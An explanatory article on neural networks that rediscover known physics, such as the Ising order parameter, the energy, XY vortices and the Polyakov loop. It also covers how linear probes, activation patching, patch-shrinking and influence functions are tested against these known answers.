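# Neural networks that rediscover known physics, and how interpretability methods check it

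## What it means to show that a network has learned a known piece of physics

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which an automatic procedure sets using examples. Since 2016 researchers have trained such networks on data from magnets, pendulums, orbits and fluids, then looked inside them and found quantities that physicists already knew. A *rediscovery* is a finding that a trained network computes a known physical quantity or law that nobody gave it explicitly.

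The physics in these cases is already known, so their value lies in testing interpretability methods, which are techniques for working out what a network computes internally. Researchers often apply these methods to language models, where there is no independent account of what they should find, so a plausible but wrong reading is hard to catch. For a magnet or a pendulum, there is such an account. A *known-answer check* is a test of an interpretability method on a network for which established theory determines what the method should find.

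The value of a passed check depends on what the researcher claims. The claim might be that a network predicts a pendulum well, that it encodes the pendulum's energy, or that it uses the energy to make its predictions. Each of these needs its own evidence, but it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the next. A model magnet is the simplest example in which one can be true without the others.

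### A magnet on a grid

The two-dimensional Ising model is a square grid with a *spin* on every site, a tiny magnet that points up ($s_i = +1$) or down ($s_i = -1$). With no outside magnetic field, the energy of a grid is

$$E = -J \sum_{\langle i,j \rangle} s_i s_j,$$

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring sites and the coupling $J$ is a positive constant. A pair that agrees contributes $-J$ and a pair that disagrees contributes $+J$. The magnetisation is the size of the average spin, $m = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i\right|$ for a grid of $N$ sites.

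Here are three grids of nine spins.

```
   A          B          C
 + + -      + + -      + + +
 + + +      + + -      + - +
 - + +      + + +      + + +
```

Grid A has seven spins up and two down, so the spins sum to 5 and the magnetisation is 5/9, about 0.56. It has twelve neighbouring pairs, six horizontal and six vertical. Each of the two down spins sits in a corner next to two up spins, which makes four disagreeing pairs and leaves eight that agree. The energy is therefore $-8J + 4J = -4J$. (Simulations usually join opposite edges of the grid so that every spin has four neighbours. The edges here are open, to keep the counting short.)

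In grid B the two down spins are side by side. The magnetisation is still 5/9, but only three neighbouring pairs have opposite spins, so the energy drops to $-6J$. Grid C has a single down spin in the middle, opposite to its four neighbours. Its energy is $-4J$, the same as grid A's, but its magnetisation is 7/9. So neither the energy nor the magnetisation determines the other.

In units where Boltzmann's constant is 1, the probability of a grid at temperature $T$ is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. Grid B has $2J$ less energy than grid A, so B is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as A at $T = J$, but only about 1.5 times as likely at $T = 5J$. Grids are mostly uniform at low temperatures and close to random at high ones.

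On a very large grid the change from one regime to the other is sharp. Lars Onsager's exact solution for an infinite grid puts the critical temperature at $T_c = 2J/\ln(1+\sqrt{2})$, about 2.269 in units of the coupling. Alamino (2024), in *Explaining the Machine Learning Solution of the Ising Model*, gives the exact magnetisation below that point as

$$m = \left(1 - \sinh^{-4}(2J/T)\right)^{1/8},$$

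which comes to 0.999 at $T = 1$, 0.911 at $T = 2$ and 0.785 at $T = 2.2$ (with $J = 1$). Above $T_c$ it is zero. Physicists call a quantity that behaves like this an *order parameter*: it is near zero in one phase of matter and clearly non-zero in another. "Near" matters for real grids, which are finite. Nine spins cannot average to zero at all, and the smallest magnetisation they allow is 1/9.

### What training changes

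Suppose a researcher wants a network that takes in a grid and returns the probability that it came from the ordered, low-temperature phase. The grid enters as a list of numbers and passes through layers. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, writes one layer as

$$\mathbf{a}^{(l)} = \sigma\left(\mathbf{W}^{(l)}\mathbf{a}^{(l-1)} + \mathbf{b}^{(l)}\right).$$

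Each neuron in the layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed non-linear function $\sigma$. The entries of $\mathbf{W}$ are the *weights*, and the outputs $\mathbf{a}$ are the *activations*. After training, the weights are fixed, while the activations change with each input. Most methods in this field work on activations.

The smallest network is one neuron with nine weights and a bias. It returns $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{s} + b)$, where $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the weights and bias start at zero, the output for grid A, which is labeled "ordered", is 0.5. The usual penalty, or *loss*, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, here 0.693. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then shifts every weight in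 the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight $w_i$ changes by a step size times $(1 - p)\,s_i$. With a step size of 0.1, the weights on the seven up spins become +0.05, the weights on the two down spins become −0.05, and the bias becomes +0.05. On a second pass, the neuron gives grid A a probability of 0.62 of being ordered, and the loss falls to 0.474.

Training repeats this over thousands of grids. If the ordered grids all point mostly up, nearly every one of them raises nearly every weight, and the stray down spins fall in different places each time. Disordered grids change the weights in random directions that roughly cancel. The weights drift towards one shared positive value, so the weighted sum becomes a multiple of the average spin, which is the magnetisation. The network learns this quantity from the labels and the symmetry of the grid, without being given it.

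A researcher could find this by *reading the weights*, which means looking at the trained numbers and writing down what they compute. Alamino did this for a network with 400 weights and a single bias, and found that the weighted sum matched the magnetisation almost perfectly. Reading the weights usually fails for networks with thousands of neurons stacked in layers, which is why the other tools exist.

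### Predicting, encoding, using

A network *predicts* well if its error is low on examples outside its training data. This is the easiest claim to establish, but it gives the least information about how the network works inside. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) describes networks that predict the motion of objects fairly accurately in the short term but violate conservation of energy. Energy is a *conserved quantity*, a function of a system's state that stays constant as the system evolves. Within a single trajectory from a diffusion model, a type of generative network, the energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the corresponding true trajectory. That ratio probably makes the violation look worse than it is, because energy barely varies in a correct trajectory and the divisor is therefore tiny. Still, the result shows that low error alone is not evidence that a network has learned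 the conservation law.

A quantity is *encoded* if a researcher can read it off the network's internal activations. The standard instrument is the *linear probe*, a linear model fitted to predict a chosen quantity from the activations:

$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{probe}}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b_{\text{probe}},$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations at one layer. Researchers usually report the result as $R^2$, which is 1 when the probe's predictions are exact and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average. The probe is linear for a reason. A more flexible one might calculate the quantity itself, and the result would then be a fact about the probe. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) makes this objection to probes whose weights change over time: they might achieve a lower error, but by approximating the physics with their own capacity.

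Even a linear probe needs a baseline. In the Ising model, for example, the average spin is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a linear probe on the raw grid recovers it perfectly without a network. Such a probe cannot recover the energy, because flipping every spin reverses the sign of any weighted sum of spins but leaves the energy unchanged. If a linear probe on the activations can recover the energy, the hidden layer has done part of the computation.

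*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) applies the same comparison to video-generating networks, testing probes on the activations against probes on the model's input. For gravity and launch angle, the activations kept an advantage of 0.40 to 0.69 even with the cleanest input, but for some other properties the advantage shrank as the input became clearer. A layer of random, untrained weights can also happen to mix its inputs in ways that help a probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, therefore recommends adding a probe on random representations as a further baseline and a control task in which the probe must fit random labels.

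A quantity is *used* if changing its internal value changes the network's output in the way the physics predicts. Testing this requires intervening on the activations. *Activation patching* replaces some activations with those from another input to see how the output changes. *Steering* changes the output by adding to or rescaling the activations along a direction. If a network relies on energy to answer a question, patching in the energy of a faster pendulum should produce the answer for the faster pendulum.

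A network can encode a physical quantity without using it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum from its full present state. A linear probe read the energy from the hidden layer with an $R^2$ of 1.00. But when they replaced the value along the energy direction with the value from a different state, the prediction moved less than it did for a comparable change in a random direction. This is plausible because the next angle and speed can be calculated from the present angle and speed without calculating the energy.

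The claims don't quite form a ladder in which use implies everything below it, because a failed probe does not rule out a causal role. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions flipped the answer, though probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the activations at those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

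Intervention can also mislead. If a network holds several copies of a quantity, overwriting one may have no effect, so Liao and Cao acknowledge that their test can understate how much the network uses the quantity. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering experiment may also succeed through an unintended mechanism.

### Correlated quantities and relabelled ones

In the magnet example, suppose a network sorts grids perfectly and its output correlates strongly with magnetisation. This does not show that the network has rediscovered the order parameter, because its output may be following energy instead. Heating the grid lowers the magnetisation and raises the energy, so the two are strongly correlated across a dataset that mixes cold and hot grids, and anything that follows one will appear to follow the other. Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*,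 found that one of their Ising networks classified by magnetisation and another, with a slightly different architecture, by energy per site.

Comparing grids that match in one quantity but differ in the other can show whether a network depends on magnetisation or energy. A network that depends only on magnetisation must give grids A and B the same output, and one that depends only on energy must give A and C the same output. It also helps to compare grids drawn at one fixed temperature, because temperature differences then can't change both quantities together.

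A different problem remains after the right quantity has been singled out. Take a network whose output is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(20m - 10)$. For magnetisations of 1/9, 5/9 and 7/9 it returns about 0.0004, 0.75 and 0.996. None of these is the magnetisation, and a plot of one against the other is an S-shaped curve. Yet the output depends on nothing else and puts the grids in exactly the order that magnetisation does. Wetzel states the general case. A neuron's value $f(\mathbf{x})$ contains the same information as a quantity $g(\mathbf{x})$ if

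$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \phi(g(\mathbf{x}))$$

for some invertible function $\phi$. When $f$ and $g$ are single numbers that vary continuously, $\phi$ either preserves the order of the values or reverses it.

The training data usually gives no reason to prefer one $\phi$ over another, so a rediscovery holds only up to the choice of $\phi$. For example, a pendulum swinging with more energy reaches a larger maximum angle, so a neuron that tracks the energy also tracks the maximum angle, and no experiment on that pendulum alone can determine which of the two the neuron represents. Physicists prefer energy because it carries over to other systems, but that reason may not apply to the network.

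There is a way to compare $f$ with $g$ without knowing $\phi$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla f(\mathbf{x}) = \phi'(g(\mathbf{x}))\,\nabla g(\mathbf{x}).$$

The gradient lists how much a function changes when each input changes slightly. The unknown $\phi$ only multiplies every entry in that list by the same number, which may be negative, so the proportions between the entries stay the same.

If we treat the spins as ordinary numbers, the test can even distinguish magnetisation from energy on a single grid. Every spin contributes equally to magnetisation, but a spin's effect on energy is proportional to the sum of its neighbours. In grid A that sum is 4 for the centre and 2 for the top right corner, so a network that follows energy should respond twice as strongly to the centre as to the corner, whatever $\phi$ is.

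### Verifying and discovering

All of this assumed that someone had already thought of magnetisation and energy. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *verifying* an interpretation from *discovering* one. A researcher with a specific idea of what a network might have learned can usually check it fairly easily, but finding a new concept with no initial idea is usually very difficult.

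Verifying that a network uses a known rule is much easier than discovering an unknown one. Nine spins have $2^9 = 512$ possible arrangements, and there are $2^{512}$ (about $10^{154}$) ways to divide those arrangements into two classes. A researcher who suspects that the network divides them by magnetisation can check by computing one number for each grid and drawing a plot. Without that hypothesis, the researcher has to find the rule among all $2^{512}$ possibilities, and realistic grids have hundreds of spins, which allow far more.

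Linear probes are tools for verification, since fitting one requires the correct values of the quantity in advance. Other tools require less prior knowledge. A *bottleneck* is a narrow layer through which a network must pass everything it needs, and the value held by one of its neurons is a *latent variable*. A bottleneck two neurons wide leaves two numbers to identify instead of possibly thousands. It does not remove the freedom in $\phi$, though. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) points out that separately trained networks can hold the same concept under different invertible transformations.

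*Symbolic regression* is a search for a short formula that fits given data or a network's outputs. Many versions imitate evolution by altering and recombining candidate formulas over many generations and keeping those that fit best. A physicist can read the result, but Wetzel objects to automatically treating it as an interpretation of the network, because a formula that reproduces the network's output may not use the same features. He instead fits formulas to the direction of the network's gradients.

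A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions, called *features*. Researchers can use one without naming a quantity beforehand, but they must then work out what each feature stands for, usually from the inputs that activate it most. According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn substantially different sets of features.

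Researchers testing whether a network can rediscover known physics already know the answer, so they may build part of it into the set-up. For example, they may make a bottleneck two neurons wide because a pendulum has two state variables, or allow sines in a formula search because the textbook equation contains one. These choices are sensible, but they rely on information that a researcher studying an unfamiliar system would have to guess.

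## Ising model classifiers and the order parameter, 2016 to 2018

The Ising magnet was also the first system in which a trained network turned out to compute an order parameter. In *Machine learning phases of matter* (2016), Carrasquilla and Melko trained a network to label snapshots of the magnet as ordered or disordered. The overview article *Machine learning meets quantum physics* (2019) credits them as the first to identify phases by supervised learning (training on labelled examples).

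The snapshots came from Monte Carlo simulations, which generate random grids with the right probabilities for a chosen temperature. Each snapshot's label depended on whether that temperature was below or above Onsager's critical value. The network received a raw list of spins, without information about which sites were neighbours. It had a hidden layer of 100 sigmoid neurons and two output neurons, one for each phase. It labelled 94% of unseen snapshots correctly on 10 by 10 grids, and up to 99% on 40 by 40 grids.

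A trained classifier also gives an estimate of the critical temperature. The researcher averages the "ordered" output over many snapshots at each temperature and finds where it falls to 1/2. On a grid of side $L$ this happens at a slightly wrong temperature $T_L$, and the error shrinks with size as

$$T_L = T_c + a L^{-1/\nu}.$$

Here $a$ is a constant and $\nu$ is a *critical exponent*, a number that describes how a system behaves near its transition. The exact values for this model are $\nu = 1$ and $T_c \approx 2.269$. In the published version of their paper, Carrasquilla and Melko extrapolated from several lattice sizes and got $T_c = 2.266 \pm 0.002$ and $\nu = 1.0 \pm 0.2$. Kim and Kim (2018) quote these estimates in *Smallest neural network to learn the Ising criticality* to compare them with their own results.

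They then gave the same network, without retraining, snapshots from a triangular lattice, where every spin has six neighbours instead of four. On grids of side 30, the two outputs crossed at a temperature of 3.636. The exact critical temperature is $4/\ln 3 \approx 3.641$. The review *Phase Transition Study meets Machine Learning* (2023) gives the later published figures as $3.65 \pm 0.01$ for the temperature and about $1.0 \pm 0.3$ for $\nu$.

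### Three neurons with thresholds

Carrasquilla and Melko explained these results with a toy network whose weights they chose by hand. Let $M$ be the average spin with its sign kept, so that the magnetisation is $|M|$. Each of three hidden neurons outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Apart from a common positive factor, which cannot change a sign, the three sums are

$$M - \epsilon, \qquad -M - \epsilon, \qquad M + \epsilon,$$

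where $\epsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1. Every neuron gives all the spins the same weight, and its bias acts as a threshold on the average. The "ordered" output then adds up the three neurons with weights 2, 1 and −1, and the "disordered" output uses −2, −2 and 1.

| Grid | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | "Ordered" output | "Disordered" output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly up ($M > \epsilon$) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
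| Mixed ($-\epsilon < M < \epsilon$) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Mostly down ($M < -\epsilon$) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The nine-spin grids A and B from the previous section both have $M = 5/9$. The toy network labels both as ordered with $\epsilon = 0.3$ and both as disordered with $\epsilon = 0.6$, although B has the lower energy. On the triangular lattice, it placed the transition at 3.634, nearly identical to the trained network's estimate.

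That proves only that a threshold on the magnetisation is enough for the task. In a second experiment, Carrasquilla and Melko trained three sigmoid neurons from random starting weights. By the end of training, each neuron's weighted sum was approximately linear in $M$. In *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks*, Suchsland and Wessel (2018) reported that the 100-neuron network was similar. Its neurons fell into four types: those that switched on only for grids pointing up, only for grids pointing down, for up and mixed grids, or for down and mixed grids.

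### The same quantity without labels

Wang (2016) showed in *Discovering Phase Transitions with Unsupervised Learning* that the labels were unnecessary, by applying principal component analysis to unlabelled Ising snapshots. This method treats each snapshot as a point in a space with one axis per spin and finds the direction along which the points spread out most. For the Ising model, that direction gives every spin almost exactly the same weight, so a snapshot's position along it is the magnetisation, up to sign and scale. The snapshots form three clusters along this direction: up, down and disordered.

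A simplified dataset shows why. Half its snapshots are perfectly ordered, pointing up or down equally often, and the other half are completely random. On a grid of 40 by 40 spins, one of the sizes Wang used, the equal-weight direction (scaled to length 1) gives each ordered snapshot a position of +40 or −40, while the random ones have a variance of 1. The variance of the whole dataset along this direction is therefore $(1600 + 1)/2$, or about 800. Along any perpendicular direction, the ordered snapshots all have position zero, so the variance is only 0.5.

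Alamino offers a more physical explanation by splitting the variance of $M$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(M) = \text{average over } T \text{ of } \mathrm{Var}(M \text{ at } T) \;+\; \text{variance over } T \text{ of the mean } M \text{ at } T.$$

He argues that the second part dominates, so the method picks out the quantity that changes most with temperature. This argument works if all the ordered snapshots point the same way. If up and down are equally common, the mean of $M$ is zero at every temperature and the second part vanishes. The spread then comes from the gap between up and down grids, as in the simplified dataset, and the method still finds the magnetisation.

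An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, should learn the magnetisation for a similar reason. If it must compress the grid to one number and the stray spins fall in unpredictable places, the most useful number records which way the spins point overall and how strongly they align. Hu, Singh and Scalettar (2017), in *Discovering Phases, Phase Transitions and Crossovers through Unsupervised Machine Learning*, trained autoencoders that captured phase transitions and critical points. They also found that principal component analysis failed to detect vortices in the XY model, where each spin is an angle instead of up or down. Vortices are swirls in the spin pattern, and they drive the model's phase transition.

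### Shrinking the patch

Carrasquilla and Melko plotted their neurons against the magnetisation because they already had it in mind. Wetzel and Scherzer wanted to extract the formula from the network without first proposing a candidate. Their network has three parts. The first applies one small subnetwork to every patch of the grid, the second averages the results, and the third turns the average into a probability. The researcher sets the patch size and reduces it until the network starts to fail.

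Wetzel and Scherzer trained a neural network on grids of 28 by 28 spins, with temperatures below 1.6 for the ordered phase and above 2.9 for the disordered phase. Guessing between the two phases gives a loss of 0.693.

| Patch | Loss on unseen snapshots |
|---|---|
| 28 × 28 (whole grid) | 0.023 |
| 1 × 2 (two neighbours) | 0.0000001 |
| 1 × 1 (single spin) | 0.19 |

Small patches restrict the network so much that most of what it computes can be worked out with algebra. A spin has two possible values, so any function of one spin equals $f_0 + f_1 s$ for some constants $f_0$ and $f_1$. Averaged over the grid, this becomes $f_0 + f_1 M$, so the single-spin network can depend only on $M$. To find the form of this dependence, Wetzel and Scherzer plotted the input of the network's last neuron against $|M|$ and found a straight line.

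For two neighbouring spins, any function has the form

$$f(s_i, s_j) = f_0 + f_1 s_i + f_2 s_j + f_3 s_i s_j.$$

The two middle terms average to multiples of $M$. The single-spin network already had $M$ and did much worse, so the improvement must come from the product $s_i s_j$. The plot confirmed this, since the last neuron's input was a linear function of the average product of neighbouring spins and had no such relation to $|M|$. That average is the energy per spin, apart from sign and a constant factor.

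This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the output can depend on the spins only through this quantity. It shows that the restricted networks use the quantity as well as encode it. But the network that received the whole grid may have worked differently, and its higher loss suggests that it did not find the same clean solution.

The method's harder test was SU(2) lattice gauge theory, a simplified relative of the theory of the force that binds quarks. Its variables sit on the links between neighbouring sites of a four-dimensional lattice, and each link carries four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The order parameter is the *Polyakov loop*, which multiplies the links along a closed line in the time direction. Wetzel and Scherzer used a lattice only two sites long in that direction, so the loop at one point in space is

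$$2\,(a_0 a_1 - b_0 b_1 - c_0 c_1 - d_0 d_1),$$

where the subscripts label the two time steps.

The network still classified almost perfectly with patches one site wide in space and two sites long in time, but it failed with patches of a single site. So the relevant information had to be in the 32 numbers in each two-site patch. Wetzel and Scherzer cut every lattice into its 512 patches, trained a new network on the individual patches, and fitted its output with a second-order polynomial in the 32 numbers. Four of the 561 terms stood out. The coefficient of $a_0 a_1$ was 7.38, and those of $b_0 b_1$, $c_0 c_1$ and $d_0 d_1$ were −7.23, −7.30 and −7.46. The other coefficients they print are below 0.3 in size. Treating the small terms and the differences among the large ones as fitting errors leaves the Polyakov loop.

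Nobody gave the network this formula, and it would be hard to arrive at by accident, but some choices made the search easier. The averaging layer gives every location equal weight, and the short time direction keeps the loop quadratic. With four time steps, the loop would be a fourth-order expression in 64 numbers, and the same polynomial fit would need 814,385 terms.

Cybiński, Enouen and colleagues (2024) later automated the shrinking in *Speak so a physicist can understand you!* They used one network with a parallel branch for each patch shape, and added a penalty that switches off unneeded branches and is heavier for complicated shapes. They tested it on a quantum version of the Ising chain. When the data came from measuring the spins along the direction in which they order, only the single-spin branch stayed on, and it computed the magnetisation. When the spins were measured along a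 direction where the magnetisation carries no information about the transition, the remaining branch computed the average product of neighbouring spins, and a straight-line fit to that average had an $R^2$ of 1.00. The method handles patches of up to 5 by 5 sites, and the number of possible shapes grows quickly beyond that.

### Magnetisation or energy

Wetzel and Scherzer got two different results by changing the network's architecture, while Suchsland and Wessel did so by changing the simulation. Suchsland and Wessel started with a network of four hidden neurons and 32 by 32 grids of spins, produced by an algorithm that flips whole clusters of spins at once. The network reached 98% accuracy, and its neurons tracked the magnetisation.

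The next experiment used an algorithm that flips one spin at a time. At low temperatures, the simulation can get stuck with half the grid up and half down, separated by long domain walls. These grids have a magnetisation near zero despite the low temperature, and the first network misclassified all of them. A 16-neuron network retrained on data that included them reached about 97% accuracy. Its weights formed crossed horizontal and vertical stripes, matching the shape of the domains. Its neurons' activations no longer had a clear relation to the magnetisation, except in strongly magnetised grids, but they showed traces of a linear relation with the energy.

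Stuck grids may also explain an odd result in Wetzel and Scherzer's work. They trained on temperatures up to 1.5 and from 3 upwards. The exact magnetisation at 1.5 is about 0.99, so a threshold on $|M|$ should separate the two groups almost perfectly, yet the single-spin network had a loss of 0.19. They too used an algorithm that flips single spins. If some of their cold grids contained domain walls, the energy would have separated the groups better than the magnetisation, but more because of the simulation than because of the phase transition.

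A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the grid, reached 99% accuracy on the domain-wall data, better than the fully connected networks. Some of Suchsland and Wessel's 2 by 2 filters averaged the local spins, and others responded to boundaries between up and down regions. Summing their outputs over the grid gives estimates of the magnetisation and the energy, respectively. The network switched from one label to the other at an energy of about $-1.4$ per spin, which agrees with the exact value at the critical temperature, $-\sqrt{2}$.

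To find out which quantity a network depends on, Suchsland and Wessel compared its accuracy with that of two simple rules, one that checks only whether the energy exceeds a threshold and one that does the same for the magnetisation. They picked a temperature $T^*$, labelled every snapshot by whether it was hotter or colder than $T^*$, and measured how accurately the trained network and each rule reproduced the labels. They repeated this for many values of $T^*$. Even on data without domain walls, the convolutional network's accuracy closely followed that of the energy rule. This makes sense above the critical temperature, where the magnetisation is always small and hardly changes with heating. The test compared only behaviour, since they did not change anything inside the network.

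In *Phase transition encoded in neural network*, Kashiwa, Kikuchi and Tomiya (2018) trained networks to predict a snapshot's temperature and found that the physical quantities the networks learned depended on how well they were trained.

### What two neurons learn

Kim and Kim took the opposite approach and simplified the network by removing neurons. They first trained 50 hidden neurons with a penalty on large weights. With a strong enough penalty, each neuron either gave every spin nearly the same weight or dropped out. With a weak penalty, this structure broke down and the estimate for the triangular lattice became poor. Accuracy on square-lattice snapshots stayed at about 95% throughout, so the change could not be detected from accuracy alone.

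They then kept two hidden neurons, one responding to $M$ and the other to $-M$, and trained only two parameters. This network estimated the transition temperature as $2.267 \pm 0.001$ for the square lattice and about 3.637 for the triangular one. These estimates were as good as those from 100 neurons, so the toy network's third neuron was unnecessary. Alamino later removed the hidden layer, which works only if all the ordered grids are magnetized in the same direction, because a single neuron can place only one threshold on $M$ and separating "mixed" from both "up" and "down" takes two.

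Locating the transition is easier than labelling each snapshot near it. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) describes a search over layer sizes in which networks clearly needed more neurons to classify snapshots close to the critical temperature. The larger networks presumably use correlations between spins that the magnetisation does not capture.

Kim and Kim (2020), in *Emergence of a finite-size-scaling function in the supervised learning*, reduced the problem to one adjustable number. Their network classifies a grid as disordered if its absolute magnetisation $|M|$ is below a threshold $\epsilon$, and training adjusts $\epsilon$ until the cold grids below it balance the hot grids above it. At the critical temperature, the typical magnetisation of a grid of width $L$ shrinks as $L^{-1/8}$, and they proved that the best threshold shrinks in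 the same way. Making the grid four times as wide therefore lowers the threshold by about 16%. The proof included the fluctuations of the magnetisation, which are large near the transition and which their 2018 derivation had ignored.

The network transfers between the square and triangular lattices because the exponent is 1/8 for both. The two lattices belong to one *universality class*, a group of systems that share their critical exponents, so a network whose threshold scales correctly for one is also correct for the other. The average outputs for different grid sizes all cross at the true critical temperature, and the conventional cut-off of 1/2 has no special significance.

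### How much the critical temperature proves

The square-lattice estimate of the critical temperature is weak evidence that a network has learned the order parameter. Carrasquilla and Melko used the exact critical temperature to label snapshots as ordered or disordered, so a network that reproduces those labels will switch its classification at about that temperature, whatever quantity it computes.

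Alamino avoided most of this circularity by training only on temperatures below 1 and above 4. His network without a hidden layer still gave transition temperatures of $2.260 \pm 0.056$ for the square lattice, $3.573 \pm 0.072$ for the triangular one and $1.538 \pm 0.035$ for the hexagonal one, where the exact value is 1.518. But the magnetisation makes the transition easy to locate. On an infinite square lattice, it is still 0.7 at a temperature of 2.242 and drops to zero by 2.269, so any threshold between 0 and 0.7 locates the transition to within about 1.2%.

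Transfer to the triangular lattice is better evidence, because none of the training labels depended on that lattice's critical temperature. It is also somewhat evidence against the network classifying by energy. At the critical temperature, the product of two neighbouring spins averages 0.707 on the square lattice and 0.667 on the triangular one, so a network that had learned the square-lattice energy threshold would estimate a triangular transition temperature that is a little too low. Detecting that error requires a precise estimate.

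A network with the wrong scaling can also give a nearly correct critical temperature. Kim and Kim applied their two-neuron network, with its two-dimensional scaling, to a three-dimensional lattice and got 4.470, less than 1% below the accepted 4.512. The estimate alone would have looked like a success, but the curves for different grid sizes no longer crossed at a single point, which revealed the failure.

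In the gauge theory, Wetzel and Scherzer found signs of the transition using principal components that had no correlation with the order parameter, the Polyakov loop. Their neural networks did depend on the loop, but they put the transition at a coupling of about 1.98, while a direct calculation from the same lattices gave 1.88. Wetzel and Scherzer attribute the difference to simulations that did not explore all the possible states.

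Suchsland and Wessel's results for the XY model show that a network can learn a physically meaningful quantity and still misplace the transition. The transition is at a temperature of 0.893, but the energy changes fastest at about 1.1. Their convolutional network relied on an estimate of the energy, and its output also changed fastest near 1.1. They then gave it the positions of the vortices, which is the information a physicist would choose, and it learned the density of vortices. Its estimate of the transition temperature was still too high, because that density also rises fastest near 1.1.

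## Harder phase transitions and the best possible classifier, 2018 to 2026

A plain average of the spins separates the phases of the Ising magnet, but no such average works for the XY model, where the spins are angles and vortices drive the transition. In *Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition*, Beach, Golubeva and Melko (2017) tested whether a network trained on raw spins would learn to detect vortices on its own.

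A program can look for a vortex by going round a square of four neighbouring sites and adding up the changes in angle, always turning the short way. If the angles are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the first three changes are +90°. The last change, from 270° back to 0°, is −270°, which is +90° the short way. The total is 360°, so the square contains a vortex. If the angles are 0°, 90°, 45° and 30°, the changes are +90°, −45°, −15° and −30°, and the total is zero. Without the short-way rule the changes would always cancel, so no weighted sum of the angles can detect a vortex. Vortices stay close to partners that rotate the opposite way until the temperature rises above about 0.893, when the pairs separate.

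A network can avoid all of this by using the magnetisation. An infinite XY grid has no magnetisation at any temperature above zero, but a finite grid does. At the transition, the magnetisation shrinks with the grid's width as slowly as in the Ising magnet. Making the grid eight times as wide lowers it by 23%.

Beach and colleagues trained a convolutional network on raw angles from grids 8 to 64 sites wide. Its accuracy improved with grid size, but its estimates of the transition temperature did not shift with size as the theory requires. They inferred that the network had learned a separate magnetisation threshold for each size.

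They supported this with a *confusion* test, which trains new networks on labels split at an arbitrary temperature $T^*$. If there is a real boundary in the data, accuracy should peak when $T^*$ is close to it. On raw spins from the largest of these grids, accuracy exceeded 98.5% for every false boundary below the true one. The networks could achieve this using a quantity that changes steadily with temperature, but not using vortices, which are too rare in cold grids. Both the magnetisation and the energy change steadily with temperature, and the test can't distinguish them. Suchsland and Wessel's XY network relied on an estimate of the energy.

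Beach and colleagues then gave the networks the vortices directly. The temperature estimates now moved towards the correct value as the grids grew, although the confusion test still peaked near 1.0. They still could not say whether the network counted the vortices, measured the distances within pairs, or computed something else from them.

Their last experiment checked the inside of a network. They designed three layers that can compute vortices exactly. One takes differences between neighbouring angles, one applies the short-way rule, and one adds up the results. They compared three versions of this network.

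| Weights in the vortex layers | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the correct values | Highest loss on grids under 16 wide, lowest on grids over 32 wide |
| Started at the correct values, then trained | Drifted away from vortices on small grids, kept them from 32 wide upwards |
| Started at random, then trained | No sign of vortices at any size |

A layer that computes vortices must output whole-number multiples of a single value, so a histogram of the layer's outputs was enough to check whether it computed them. On large grids, the vortex solution was stable and had the lowest loss of the three solutions, but training from a random start never reached it.

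### Which training examples matter

The vortex layer works as a check only because someone knew how to build it. Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2020), in *Phase Detection with Neural Networks*, used a method that needs no candidate quantity at the start. It estimates how the loss on one test example would change if a researcher removed one training example and retrained the network. Retraining thousands of times is too expensive, so they used an approximation called an *influence function*:

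$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}})^T\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{train}}).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The gradient on the right measures how the loss on the training example changes with the weights. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts that gradient into a shift of the weights. The gradient on the left converts the shift into a change in the test loss. A positive value means the training example was helpful, because removing it would raise the test loss.

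The system was a ring of 12 sites with six quantum particles that repel their neighbours. The particles spread evenly when the repulsion is weak (a liquid phase) and settle on every other site when it is strong (a charge-density wave). The order parameter is the average difference in occupation between neighbouring sites. The network received each quantum state as 924 numbers, one for every way of placing six particles on 12 sites.

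If the network relies on the order parameter, all the liquid examples should be about equally influential, since their order parameter is almost zero. The influence values did form a nearly flat line for test states in the liquid phase. For test states in the wave phase, the most helpful examples were those with the most similar order parameter.

In a second, more convincing test, Dawid and colleagues applied the trained network to states with an extra repulsion between next-nearest neighbours, which moves the transition from a repulsion strength of 1 to 1.85. The helpful training examples shifted to those with a similar order parameter. If the network had matched states by repulsion strength, it would still have depended on examples with the same strength.

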